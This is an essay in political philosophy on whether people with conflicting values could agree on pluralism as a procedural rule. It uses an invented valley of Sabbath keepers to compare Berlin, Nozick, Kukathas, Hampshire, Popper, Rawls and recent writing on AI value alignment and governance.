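# Pluralism as an agreement among people with different values

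## Agreeing on rules while disagreeing about values

People who disagree about how human beings ought to live often have to share a territory and a set of laws, and political philosophers have long asked whether they could at least agree on the rules. For example, two communities might share a valley. The keepers believe nobody should work on the Sabbath, the weekly day of rest, while the neighbours want to work when they like. Even if the keepers can rest undisturbed, they think a neighbour who ploughs on the Sabbath does wrong and makes the valley worse.

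What a person wants the world or human lives to be like is an object-level value. The keepers' wish that everyone rest on the Sabbath is one, and so is the neighbours' wish for lives in which they work when they like. Suppose the two communities argue for years and nobody budges. They might still agree that each will follow its own calendar on its own side of the river, or that the whole valley will vote every spring, or that a judge from the next valley will decide. Each of these is a procedural principle, meaning a rule for settling or containing disputes that leaves open which way of life is best. If both communities accept the same one, they have a meta-level agreement: they agree on a procedural principle while their object-level values still differ. (A procedural principle need not be free of values. In a forum debate about extrapolating human values, a commenter on Soares's *Don’t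 leave your fingerprints on the future* objected that even a definition of coercion expresses some.)

The quarrel in the valley is about ends. Berlin (1969) argues in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, and these are technical questions that experts or machines can settle. If both communities cared only about the harvest and disagreed about whether a weekly day of rest makes it bigger or smaller, an agronomist could run a trial. But they disagree about whether they owe God a day of rest, which a trial can't settle.

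The hope that both sides could accept one rule anyway is fairly recent. In *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, Larmore (1994) calls it distinctively modern to think that political principles, because they are coercive, should be justifiable to everyone they bind. On this view, they should rest as far as possible on a minimal morality that reasonable people share across their religious differences. Before the seventeenth century, he writes, it seemed evident that political association existed to bring people into harmony with God's purposes or to serve some other complete vision of the good life. On that older view, everyone in the valley should follow the right calendar.

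### Four things called pluralism

One candidate rule for the valley is that people with different values may each live by their own values within common limits. This rule is usually called pluralism. The name is unfortunate because it also refers to at least three other things, and people who accept the rule may reject two of them.

"Pluralism" sometimes refers to the fact that people in the same society hold different values and show no sign of stopping. In *Pluralism*, an encyclopedia article that sorts the word's many uses, Yumatle (2015) reads the American philosopher John Rawls's "reasonable pluralism" as a sociological description of disagreement in liberal democracies, with no view about what values are. Larmore calls Rawls's use of the word misleading. One can see why, since people in the valley disagree about the Sabbath whether or not God commanded it, and the keepers can admit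 this without giving up any of their beliefs. The disagreement also doesn't settle which rules to adopt, because a keeper could take it as a reason for a treaty or for a crusade.

Pluralism is also a theory about values themselves, and its best-known source is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. He rejected monism, the belief that all genuine values ultimately fit together, so that a wise enough person could grade every option on one scale. Berlin thought ordinary experience did not support this belief. Liberty conflicts with equality, justice with generosity, and public loyalties with private ones, and choosing one means giving up something valuable that the other does not replace. He took this to be true in principle, so that even wholly good and rational people with wholly clear ideas could not avoid such losses by thinking more.

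Philosophers call such values incommensurable, meaning that no common standard measures every trade-off between them. On Yumatle's account, a pluralist can still judge, without being arbitrary, that courage matters more than following the rules in a particular situation. She cannot derive the judgement from a permanent ranking, and she counts the broken rule as a loss. The theory also differs from relativism, on which a moral judgement is right or wrong only relative to a culture. A relativist would say that the keepers are right by their standards and the neighbours by theirs, which leaves them little to argue over. A follower of Berlin expects to find the conflict inside each community too, as when a keeper watches his cut hay spoil in the rain on the Sabbath. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin mentions many ambiguities and even obscurities in his account that other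 philosophers have worked on.

Berlin sometimes wrote as if the theory supported the rule. He argued that people place immense value on the freedom to choose because they face choices between equally ultimate ends, and his closing pages recommend "Pluralism, with the measure of 'negative' liberty that it entails". Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people. The word "entails" is hard to reconcile with a remark from a 1991 book of interviews, quoted by Yumatle, in which Berlin said he believed in both liberalism and pluralism, but they "are not logically connected".

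Later philosophers have criticised the step from one to the other. Yumatle reports two objections. George Crowder argues that hard choices may be unavoidable without being desirable, so nothing follows about the value of being free to make them. John Gray argues that if no value ranks above the rest, freedom of choice doesn't either. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, by Arneson, rejects William Galston's version of the argument, in which people should be free to live as they choose, short of certain harms to others, because goods are many and incommensurable. Yumatle suggests in reply that liberal pluralists need not rank choice above everything else, and can protect it because people must choose in a world of plural values, much as they must breathe. This reply seems weak, since people still choose between rival goods under very strict laws. In a valley with one compulsory Sabbath,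 for example, a farmer still has to decide between his family and his fields on the other six days.

It would help the keepers and the neighbours if people could accept either Berlin's theory or the rule without the other. The keepers believe that one commandment outranks the harvest always and everywhere, so an agreement that required the theory would exclude them. They could still accept the rule for other reasons, such as a belief that God takes no pleasure in forced rest. A convinced value pluralist could also reject the rule. He might hold that shared rest and personal liberty are both real goods, and judge that shared rest matters more in this valley.

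Someone might also call himself a pluralist simply because he thinks variety is good. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) defends a view of this kind in a February blog post, *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*. He starts from a draft paper by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who value moral diversity for its effects. A society whose members care intensely about different things can pursue more goals at once. Some people who develop odd moral visions turn out to be right, as the first abolitionists of slavery were. And individuals can take up the moral priorities that suit their temperaments. Schwitzgebel agrees that these benefits are real and adds that diversity, including moral diversity, is good for its own sake.

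He argues from a thought experiment about a planet on the far side of the galaxy that nobody on Earth will ever see or affect. He asks whether readers would hope for a sterile rock there or for life, and if life, whether only microbes or reefs and rainforests. He expects most to choose the richer option each time, and also to hope for creatures that can make art, tell jokes and wonder about the stars. Then he asks whether those creatures should all share the same values. He hopes they would differ, quarrel without genocide, and try out a great range of lives. Since the planet can do nothing for us, he takes this hope to show that we already value diversity in itself. He sees no good reason to make an exception for ethics. In his view, many ethical questions have no single best answer, and the ethical values of a farmer or a civil rights lawyer are too bound up with the rest of their lives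 to be separated and made uniform.

Schwitzgebel admits that he has stated the view vividly without arguing for it, so he gives readers who lack the intuition no reason to adopt it. A commenter on the post raised another objection using the trolley problem, in which a bystander must decide whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley and so changes who dies. The commenter asked whether a world would be better because some people pull the lever and others don't. If one of the two decisions is correct, it seems odd to want a mixture, and moral correctness ought to take priority. Likewise, the keepers believe that the question of the Sabbath has a correct answer, so the variety that Sabbath ploughing adds to the world will not lead them to look on it more favourably.

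Berlin's theory is also distinct from enthusiasm for variety. Yumatle argues that pluralists have no duty to increase diversity, because if diversity always outranked other goods, it would be the single supreme value that pluralists deny. Her example is a geneticist's claim that scientists could clone a Neanderthal baby with the help of a surrogate mother, an experiment that a pluralist can consistently oppose. A love of variety also doesn't reliably lead to the rule of living and letting live. If free mixing in the valley would make the keepers' grandchildren forget the Sabbath, someone who valued diversity above all might want to keep the communities apart by force.

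The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) places the rule itself under political pluralism, the question of how far governments may restrict people's freedom to act on their values. It says this is too often called "value pluralism". Political scientists also use "political pluralism" for the competition of interest groups. An older edition of the entry distinguishes versions of political pluralism by strength. The strongest holds that all value systems are equally true, and so presumably all deserve toleration. A weaker version holds only that they all deserve toleration. The most common version extends toleration only to reasonable value systems.

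The Sabbath keepers could never agree that their neighbours' beliefs are as true as their own. They might agree to toleration, because it doesn't require them to change what they believe about the Sabbath. A keeper can go on thinking that his neighbours offend God every week by ploughing that day, and teach his children so, and still agree not to interfere. His reasons for agreeing can differ from theirs. Rawls calls it an overlapping consensus when people endorse the same political principles as right, each for reasons drawn from their own worldview.

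### Four claims about such an agreement

Whether people with different values could settle on pluralism, or on some other procedural principle, is really several questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence. Four claims keep them apart:

1. Given the values they hold now, all the parties could accept some procedural principle.
2. If they did accept it, it would stay acceptable to them when circumstances changed.
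3. Humans have no built-in motive for it, no inborn drive to let other people live by values they reject.
4. Something other than such a motive could bring people to accept it.

An agreement is stable if the parties keep to it after power, numbers or beliefs change. Say the communities are equal in size when they agree on separate calendars. Forty years later the keepers, who have larger families, outnumber the neighbours four to one and could close every field by force. If they leave the neighbours alone, the agreement was stable against that change. It might still break if a preacher persuaded the keepers that God punishes whole valleys for the sins of a few.

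Convergence, by contrast, means that people move towards the same procedural principles. The keepers may at first want one law for the whole valley and the neighbours may want a vote, and over time both may come to accept separate calendars while still holding different values. If every neighbour took up the Sabbath, that would be convergence on values, and the valley would no longer need a rule to contain the quarrel. Convergence on a rule doesn't guarantee stability, since two communities can accept the same rule and drop it within a year.

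None of the four claims follows from the others. For each claim, one can describe a valley in which only that claim is true.

- Both communities would accept separate calendars today, out of an inborn dislike of meddling and for no other reason that could ever move them. The keepers would tear up the arrangement as soon as they had the numbers. An acceptable principle exists here, and the other three claims are false.
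- The communities' present convictions rule out every principle, their inborn dislike of meddling is too weak to help, and no bargain or schooling could shift them. Had their ancestors happened to settle the valley under separate calendars, though, habit would have preserved the arrangement through every later change. Only the claim about stability is true.
- Nobody has any inborn tolerance, nobody could accept any principle, any truce would collapse at the first shift in strength, and nothing could bring people round. This is the bleakest of the valleys, and the claim about the missing motive is the only true one in it.
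- The adults have a little inborn tolerance but reject every rule. Shared schools would lead their children to accept one, and the children would abandon it once either side grew stronger. Only the claim about another route is true.

These valleys are invented, but confusing the claims can lead to real mistakes. Even if humans have no instinct for tolerance, pluralism may still be possible, since most people stop at traffic lights without having an instinct to do so. Proving that every party has good reason to accept a principle does not show that any of them will. And a century of peace between the keepers and the neighbours might mean only that neither side could have won a war.

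The claim about acceptability also depends on the terms offered, and "within common limits" could cover many different terms. Berlin wrote that where to draw the line between private life and public authority is "a matter of argument, indeed of haggling", because nobody's activity is so private that it never obstructs other people. For example, Sabbath keepers at prayer can hear their neighbours' mill across the river on a still morning.

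## What the parties would be agreeing to

Political philosophers have proposed two main kinds of agreement between communities with different values. In the first, everyone has a right to leave the community they live in, and each community otherwise runs itself largely as it likes. In the second, communities take their disputes to courts, councils or assemblies that must hear each side before deciding. People call both pluralism, though someone who would gladly accept one might refuse the other.

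### Communities that people can leave

The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known case for a right to leave in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked readers to imagine any world they would like to live in, but gave every inhabitant the same power to imagine another world and move there. A reader who made himself absolute monarch would soon lose all his subjects, because they would imagine the same world without him and move to it. A world can last only if it contains no group whose members would all do better by leaving together. Game theorists have a related idea called the core, which is the set of divisions of goods where no group can make all its members better off by withdrawing with what it owns.

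Nozick then argued that a community would admit a newcomer only if his presence was worth at least as much to its members as what they gave up to have him. But the newcomer can imagine any number of rival communities, and they will bid for him until he receives about as much as he contributes, like a worker in a perfectly competitive labour market. Nozick offered this reasoning as intuitive and simplified, and he did not prove that any world would last. He also forbade a reader to design people in ways the reader knows will make them prefer the reader's world. Otherwise, the reader could imagine inhabitants who want nothing more than to be his slaves, and they would never leave.

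Nozick thought the nearest real thing to utopia would be a wide range of communities that people can join if the members accept them and leave when they want to. A central authority would stop communities from invading one another and protect the right to leave. He called this the framework for utopia and equated it with the minimal state, which protects people's rights and does little else. The Fraser Institute's introductory chapter *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) uses the example of Amish communities that do without electricity. Outsiders may think electricity would improve Amish lives, but they have no grounds for forbidding such a community as long as it holds nobody captive. Another community might own everything in common and refuse to let members stay if they keep their wages to themselves. It is possible that none of the communities in this libertarian framework would be libertarian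 themselves.

Nozick's main argument was that people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all. He listed more than thirty people, from Socrates and the Buddha to Elizabeth Taylor and Frank Sinatra, and asked whether one kind of life would be best for all of them. This will not persuade the keepers, who think everyone should rest on the Sabbath. Nozick had another argument for people like them. Even if one kind of community were best for everyone, no planner could work out its details in advance, and the best way to find it would be to let people try many kinds and abandon the bad ones. A keeper who believes his neighbours would take up the Sabbath if they saw it well kept should therefore welcome the framework. But a keeper who believes people will always be too corrupt to choose rightly has no reason to, as Nozick admitted in a footnote.

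The keepers also have an external preference, meaning a preference about how other people live. Nozick did not count Sabbath-breaking in a distant town as a harm to them, however unhappy the thought makes them. He allowed much stricter rules in a face-to-face community, where people cannot avoid seeing what offends them, and especially on land that the members own together. He also asked whether a majority may ban whatever it finds offensive in other places, such as the village street, but wrote that he could not resolve the question. The same question applies to the mill that the keepers can hear during prayers.

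The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would leave communities even more to themselves. In *The liberal archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) argues that the fundamental principle of a free society is freedom of association. Norton (2003) explains in a review of the book, *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, that the sea in the title's metaphor is the society and the islands are its associations. The society counts as liberal because people may form associations and move between them, whatever rules each one has. Members make and enforce those rules, and anyone who won't comply leaves or faces exclusion. Minorities get no special rights to protect their culture.

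Kukathas gives two reasons for this. Forcing different groups into a common culture causes conflict, some of it violent, and people suffer when they have to act against their conscience, so much that some would rather die. Neither reason depends on the value of choosing one's own life, which Kukathas thinks many liberals overrate. He describes a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his coast and could hardly evaluate his beliefs. He has friends, family, a skill he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning, and it may be in his interest to avoid challenges to his worldview. The keepers could accept this argument without conceding anything about the Sabbath. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim but argue that freedom of exit does not protect conscience adequately. For example, a keeper who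 comes to believe that God wants rest on a different day would have to either act against her conscience or lose her home.

*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), by the blogger Scott Alexander, starts with a complaint about the ordinary liberal rule that people may do whatever doesn't harm others. If harm means only violence and theft, the rule overlooks real damage, such as the damage done by cigarette advertising. If harm includes indirect damage to the moral fabric of society, people can once again demand bans on each other's ways of life. A Sabbath keeper could say, for example, that ploughing on the Sabbath harms him by tempting his sons. Alexander proposes letting people settle among others who agree with them about what counts as harm.

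Alexander imagines a wizard who gives a ship and directions to an uncharted archipelago to any group large enough to start a colony. Each colony writes a charter and picks its own government, even an absolute monarchy. A common government called UniGov forbids war between colonies and stops them from damaging one another, for instance through carbon emissions, or broadcasting to a colony that doesn't want to listen. Anyone who wants to leave gets a free ticket, though people who move away after using a colony's expensive schools may have to pay extra tax. UniGov will destroy a city that tries to hold people back. Alexander thinks the threat of departure would restrain oppressors, because factory owners whose workers can all leave must treat them better.

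He also gives good reasons to doubt this. Americans who prefer Canada's policies can move to a rich neighbouring country that speaks their language, and almost none do. Few move between the fifty states for political reasons either. Friends, jobs and houses keep people where they are. Since there is also no empty archipelago, he doubts that the scheme is a practical solution and recommends small steps towards it, mostly through subcultures and online communities.

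Leaving is harder still for someone who can't take anything along. Hutterites are a Christian group whose colonies own their goods jointly, and in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) the Supreme Court of Canada refused a share of the common property to men whom their colony had expelled. Leaving a group may also achieve little if the group's influence extends beyond its members. *Thinking About Groups*, a 2017 post on the blog Crooked Timber, describes an association that shuns one family and ostracises any white person who refuses to join in. The post concludes that a social order resembling apartheid could sustain itself this way while everyone merely exercised their freedom of association.

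### Institutions that hear both sides

In *Justice Is Conflict* (1999), the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued that people will never agree on a full account of what is good or just, and that conflict is normal both in a city and within a single mind. He thought they could still share the practice of hearing the other side. Someone deliberating alone weighs considerations for and against, much as advocates present them to a judge, and Hampshire thought that people learn the private habit from the public one. A Sabbath keeper who wonders whether he may pull an ox out of a ditch that day is therefore already using the procedure he needs for dealing with his neighbours. Hampshire concluded that everyone ought to respect fair procedure, whatever they think a good life is. The institutions that carry it out, such as courts and councils, vary from place to place and owe much of their authority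 to local history.

The step from the private habit to the public one is doubtful. When the Sabbath keeper weighs the ox against the commandment, he considers only reasons he already takes seriously. His neighbour's wish to get the hay in isn't among them, so nothing in his private reasoning commits him to hearing his neighbour. Even if both communities accept the principle, they still have to settle who will judge, who may bring a case and which questions are open. And a fair hearing, in which the neighbours have their say, can still end with a law that everyone rest on the Sabbath.

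Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) cite Hampshire for a similar picture in *Societal and technological progress*, a paper on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems should behave among people who disagree. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they present the paper as their own opinion. They do not expect discussion to bring everyone to one ethics. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, an image from the American philosopher Richard Rorty. Each patch is a community with its own norms, and the stitches are courts, legislatures, negotiation and cultural habits of compromise. People may go along with these institutions because they think the process is legitimate, because it serves their interests, or from inertia. Some obey only under coercion, as when the US federal government enforced school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*.

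They propose four design principles for AI:

- Contextual grounding: an AI system should have rich information about the setting it works in, including the place, people's social roles and local customs.
- Community customization: communities should be able to shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within broader limits set by society.
- Continual adaptation: AI systems should go on learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
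- Polycentric governance: users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share the decisions, each with a defined role.

For example, a mildly offensive joke might be acceptable from an AI that helps comedy writers but unacceptable from one that handles a company's technical support.

Leibo and colleagues expect the communities in their quilt to come into conflict. For example, a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and environmental groups lobby for rules that bind people with other priorities. In both cases a group applies its norms to outsiders, and they think a robust society must often manage such claims rather than simply reject them. Alexander's islands avoid these conflicts by keeping people apart. The quilt seems to describe the valley better, since everyone there uses the same bridge. However, the principles leave important terms to be negotiated,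 because a community may customise its norms only within society's broader limits, and the keepers and the neighbours disagree about those limits.

### Children who never chose

All the schemes that rely on people being free to leave assume that members could have chosen another community, but children don't choose the one they are born into. This problem arose in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen, and a local court fined Amish parents five dollars each for taking theirs out after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen. The parents believed that high school would draw their children away from the faith and endanger their salvation, and the US Supreme Court sided with them on grounds of religious freedom. Justice Douglas dissented in part, objecting that the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's without finding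 out what the children wanted. Only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified about her own views.

*Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* divides liberals by whether they put autonomy or toleration first, and predicts that the two camps will disagree about cases like this one. Kukathas puts toleration first. The philosopher Will Kymlicka puts autonomy first and would not tolerate a group that denies schooling to girls. Norton mostly agrees with Kukathas about adults but thinks that exit must be a real option. In a modern Western country, he writes, this means at least that everyone gets an education and that people who leave can find other means of support. He would also have the state step in when parents refuse medical care for a child. According to a review of *Liberal Pluralism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Galston lets groups ignore many familiar liberal rights internally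 but also requires them to secure a right to leave that is effective, not merely formal.

Kukathas answers such worries, including the charge that his archipelago could become a "mosaic of tyrannies", by pointing to the state's record of failed interventions. Norton thinks this record is a reason for caution but does not show that intervention is never justified. Norton seems right, since a government that has often wrongly removed children from their families may still be right to treat a child for diphtheria.

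In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that a right to leave is of least use to the people who most need it. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry earlier and learn from childhood that their role is to obey. A woman of twenty with two babies and no trade has the same right to leave as her brother but is much less able to use it. Okin added that many such women don't want to leave. They love their families and their religion and would like better treatment at home, which a right to leave doesn't give them.

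In *Culture Constrains*, a reply to an earlier essay by Okin, Halley observes that children absorb whatever culture they grow up in, until it is part of who they are. This is a problem for Nozick, whose argument worked only because he forbade people to create inhabitants who would prefer their world. Parents try to do something like that every day, and the keepers would say that this is what bringing up a child means. Nozick knew that children were a problem. He thought they must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but he also noted that a community might badly want its young people not to hear of a sexually freer one a hundred miles away, and he did not resolve the conflict.

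Alexander does resolve it, by having UniGov enforce strict laws on child-rearing and send a representative to teach every child a compulsory class about the other communities, which tells them where to find the nearest office where they can ask to leave. He calls this solution practical but admits it isn't elegant. It probably answers part of Okin's objection, since a girl would at least know that she could leave and how. It would help her less if she wanted to stay in her community but on better terms. But a keeper who worries about what his children see across the river would worry much more about the teacher.

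Hampshire's principle supports Justice Douglas, who complained that the Court had largely failed to hear the children's side. But a rule that the child must be heard doesn't determine how much her opinion should count, and a fourteen-year-old forms her opinion under the upbringing that is in dispute. The four principles in the quilt paper were not written for schools. If someone applied them there, parents, school boards and courts would share the decision, which is roughly what happened in Wisconsin. The resulting settlement, which required school only through eighth grade, is a compromise that either side could call arbitrary.

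### A group that would end the agreement

The preacher who wants one compulsory calendar poses a different problem, because he can use the freedom the agreement gives him to recruit people who will abolish it. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, argued in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that if the tolerant put up with everything, the intolerant will destroy them and tolerance too. He called this the paradox of tolerance. Popper thought it would be very unwise to suppress intolerant opinions as long as argument and public opinion can keep them in check, though people often cite the note as a licence to silence them. He claimed a right to use force, if necessary, against people who refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen, and teach them to answer arguments with fists or pistols.

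In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that an intolerant preacher has no grounds for complaint if the others silence him, since people can complain only when someone breaks a principle that they accept themselves. But this does not give the others the right to silence him. Rawls allowed that only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. He expected that members of an intolerant sect would tend to grow attached to just institutions if they lived under them. If a sect grew too fast for that to happen, Rawls conceded, philosophy alone could not settle what to do.

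The schemes built on exit can easily stop an invader, since both Nozick and Alexander give a central authority the force to do so. They offer much less protection against patient recruitment. Nozick let individuals sign away their own freedom, even into slavery, and noted that if everyone did so, the framework would stop operating until the next generation came of age. A persuasive enough preacher could therefore end it lawfully. Alexander imagines that Christians and atheists alike would be intensely proud of the archipelago that lets them stay different, which assumes there would be no such preacher. Kukathas's case for toleration protects the preacher's right to run his own community as harshly as its members will bear, and that community may be where he trains his recruits.

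Someone who shouts down his opponents has broken Hampshire's one rule. But if the preacher waits his turn and argues politely for abolishing hearings, the rule requires everyone to listen. Leibo and colleagues pay less attention to doctrine and more to power, and want to prevent any one patch from growing so dominant that it threatens the whole quilt. In the valley, their test and Popper's would pick out different people. A dozen armed zealots on a hillside fit Popper's description but threaten very little. The peaceful keepers, once they outnumber their neighbours four to one, have broken no rule of Popper's or Rawls's, but a court that followed the quilt paper might still want to limit what their majority can do.

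### One river and one army

Communities on opposite banks of a river can keep separate calendars. But if one dams the river for its mill, the water rises on both banks. Someone on the other bank who dislikes the new level can leave, but he would lose his field and the river would stay as high.

Nozick conceded that real communities, unlike imaginary worlds, come into conflict with each other. He gave a central authority the job of settling these conflicts reasonably, and referred readers to the existing literature on federations and the division of powers for ways to control it. Alexander has UniGov halt carbon emissions that threaten other colonies, but he doesn't explain how it would decide how much carbon is too much, which depends partly on how people weigh factories against coastlines. He also has every colony contribute to a common army. Some groups, such as the Amish, refuse military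 service on principle, and a colony of pacifists that moved to the archipelago to live by its own values would still have to pay for soldiers.

It is less clear how much power Kukathas would give a common authority. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, a libertarian blog post, says he rejects Nozick's claim that the framework is equivalent to the minimal state. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) says he sympathizes with some forms of anarchism but does not reject every role for the state.

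Hampshire's proposal suits such cases much better. Somebody has to set the height of the dam, and people on both banks can put their case first. Leibo and colleagues describe two further obstacles to AI safety that also apply to a flood wall. Each community may wait to see whether the other will start digging, and once the wall stands, each has a reason to let the other pay for repairs. They also argue that even a goal as widely shared as preventing human extinction forces choices between values once it is specific enough to act on, because people must decide which sacrifices to accept and whose idea of a good future to protect. For instance, the keepers and the neighbours both want the valley safe from raiders, but they will still have to decide whether to keep watch on the Sabbath.

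### What the proposals have in common

The overlap between these proposals is small. No community may conquer another or use violence to change how it lives. When communities conflict over something they share, a common body hears the dispute and can enforce its ruling, although Kukathas might want that body to be very weak. Nozick later defended a minimum of about this size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* reports his view that a society may compel only an "ethics of respect", a set of rights against interference by others. A right to leave is central for Nozick, Kukathas and Alexander, but it doesn't follow from the quilt or from Hampshire's principle, since a court could give a runaway apprentice a fair hearing and still send him back to his master.

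Beyond this minimum, people use "pluralism" for rules that are incompatible with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* distinguishes a group's right to exclude people, a member's right to leave, and the group's right to run its own affairs. The proposals conflict mostly over how far that last right extends. Kukathas would let the keepers teach their children as conscience directs, while Alexander would send in a teacher. Nozick would never let a council impose the Sabbath on the whole valley, but Hampshire's council could do so after hearing everyone.

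These differences would become clear the first time a keeper's fourteen-year-old daughter crossed the river and asked to attend the neighbours' school. Under Alexander's rules, she would already have the address of the office that arranges departures, and her father would face UniGov's army if he blocked the bridge. Kukathas gives priority to toleration, which suggests leaving the matter to the keepers. Hampshire would want a council to hear from her father, the school and perhaps the girl. Nozick left cases like hers open. Her father and the schoolmaster could both have voted for pluralism the year before, each sure that it supported his position.

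## Whether agreement in the abstract settles anything concrete

The keepers and the neighbours could both sign a statement that everyone in the valley should live well. People whose aims clash in detail often agree when they describe those aims more generally. In the forum post *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, Ruthenis (2023) explores the hope that this general agreement could settle the details, asking whether humanity shares preferences that a powerful AI system could safely pursue.

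In the post's example, one person loves pizza and hates seafood so much that it offends him to know any exists, while another loves seafood and hates pizza. Their perfect worlds are incompatible, but both could be happy enough in a world where people eat what they like and never have to deal with what they hate. They want different foods, but in more abstract terms both want tasty food. Ruthenis suggests that at a very high level of abstraction most people's preferences might be the same, perhaps a preference for human flourishing.

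The post gives a counting argument for this hypothesis, though it admits the support is slight. An abstract description has fewer variables than a detailed one, just as there are fewer countries than people, and each variable can take fewer values. Many detailed preferences must therefore correspond to the same abstract one, including some that conflict. This is true, but it shows only that a vague enough description will cover some conflicting preferences, not that the people who hold them will stop quarrelling.

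The food example works partly because eating is private. The seafood hater gives up an external preference, his wish that nobody eat seafood, and still gets his pizza. Ruthenis adds that the seafood hater will be content with this only if hating food is not his core value. Some keepers would say that obedience to God is their core value, and that the commandment covers the whole valley.

### A model with six states

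A commenter on the post objected that people who want different things may also build different abstractions. If someone describes the world as having only two states, good and bad, nearly everyone will favour turning the bad state into the good one. But two people who disagree about which real situations count as good will disagree about every real action. Ruthenis replied that sound abstractions don't depend on what anyone wants, and that good and bad are not objective states in this sense. If a long list of particle positions describes two bodies orbiting each other, for instance, anyone who simplifies the list properly will find two bodies.

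Ruthenis proposed a toy model to make the point precise. The world can be in one of six states, a to f. Everyone agrees that a, b and c count as x, while d, e and f count as y. One person prefers a to b and b to c, the other prefers c to b and b to a, and both rank d, e and f far lower. In the valley, a could be a Sabbath on which everyone must rest, b separate calendars, and c no day of rest for anybody, while d, e and f could be a war, a famine and a flood. Then x means the valley avoids disaster, and y means it suffers one.

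The model has no numbers, so suppose that a keeper and a neighbour value the states as follows, and that a, b and c are equally likely if x comes about.

| State | Keeper | Neighbour | Keeper who minds c more |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (everyone rests) | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| b (separate calendars) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| c (nobody rests) | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| d, e, f (disasters) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average value of x | 9 | 9 | 6.7 |

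Both people prefer x to y by 9 points to 0, and neither loses more than 2 points if the other gets his favourite outcome within x. In the last column, c is worth less to the keeper. He still prefers x to y by a wide margin, but he now loses 9 points out of 10 if the neighbour gets his favourite outcome. If c falls to −18, x is still worth a third of a point to the keeper on average, so he prefers it to y even though he would rather have a flood than c. Ruthenis excluded this case by assuming that everyone puts c far above the disasters. We can't tell from the shared preference for x whether that assumption is true.

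The keeper's preference for x also depends on who will choose among a, b and c. If he thinks the neighbours will choose, he will expect x to lead to c, which he values at −18, so he would prefer y. A procedural principle is supposed to settle who chooses, so the two sides would need such a principle before they could be sure they agree about x.

The commenter similarly objected that the two people still had to discuss a, b and c before they could compromise on b, and that they might fight over a and c instead. Ruthenis answered that the compromise is a detail, because both could accept a random draw from x without comparing anything further. This is reasonable with the table's original numbers, since the draw and the compromise are each worth 9 points to both people. But if c is worth 1 to the keeper, the draw is worth 6.7 to him, while separate calendars are still worth 9. The neighbour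 gets 9 either way, so the compromise helps the keeper without hurting the neighbour, and they can discover this only by comparing the details. If c is worth −20 to the keeper, he would refuse the draw. A draw is also a strange way to reach pluralism, because it has a two-in-three chance of putting the whole valley under one rule.

Someone in the thread then applied the model to himself and a flatworm, with a as his ideal world, b as the world as it is, and c as the flatworm's ideal world. He wouldn't stop improving the world because the flatworm likes it as it is, and he wouldn't be happy enough in a flatworm utopia. Ruthenis replied that the commenter would be quite happy there compared with the worlds that are bad for both, and that he refuses to compromise because he doesn't care about the flatworm and it has little bargaining power. Ruthenis added that the model leaves out finer options,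 such as preserving the cubic mile around the flatworm while the commenter gets the rest of the universe. Everyone might have a safe garden of their own, and would only have to accept knowing that the other gardens exist.

Separate gardens are a form of pluralism, so this reply is the most useful one for the valley. But the gardens come from looking at the situation in more detail and finding an option that the six states had left out. The parties would still have to bargain over how to divide the land, since a cubic mile is not an even split. Separate gardens also wouldn't resolve the keepers' complaint, because they object to knowing that Sabbath-breakers are ploughing in the next garden.

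If people's values don't coincide at any level, Ruthenis's fallback is to multiply their scores instead of adding them, because a sum can favour a person whose scores are enormous. In the table, the sum is 18 for a, b and c, and the products are 80, 81 and 80, so separate calendars win. However, the winner depends on where each person's zero lies. Adding 100 to each of the neighbour's scores doesn't change his preferences, but the products become 1,080, 981 and 880, and the compulsory Sabbath wins. Another commenter said more generally that any way of combining people's preferences needs weights, and that nobody has found weights that are objectively right.

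### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

People who can't agree on a goal might still agree on what they are arguing about. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, call this meta-consensus. They want to keep disagreement about values, beliefs and policies, and look for agreement one level up:

- Normative meta-consensus: each side accepts that the other's values are legitimate, though they disagree about which should take priority.
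- Epistemic meta-consensus: each side accepts that the other's beliefs about the facts are credible and relevant.
- Preference meta-consensus: the sides agree on which options are acceptable, or on how the options relate to one another.

Dryzek and Niemeyer's main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in Australia's far north. Some people wanted to keep it open because the local community needed access, and others wanted to close it because it harmed the forest. Hardly anyone was hostile to either the community or the forest, so a normative meta-consensus already existed. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite psychological research in which most people accept the same basic values in the abstract but differ over priorities and particular cases. Surveys about democratic principles have found a similar gap.

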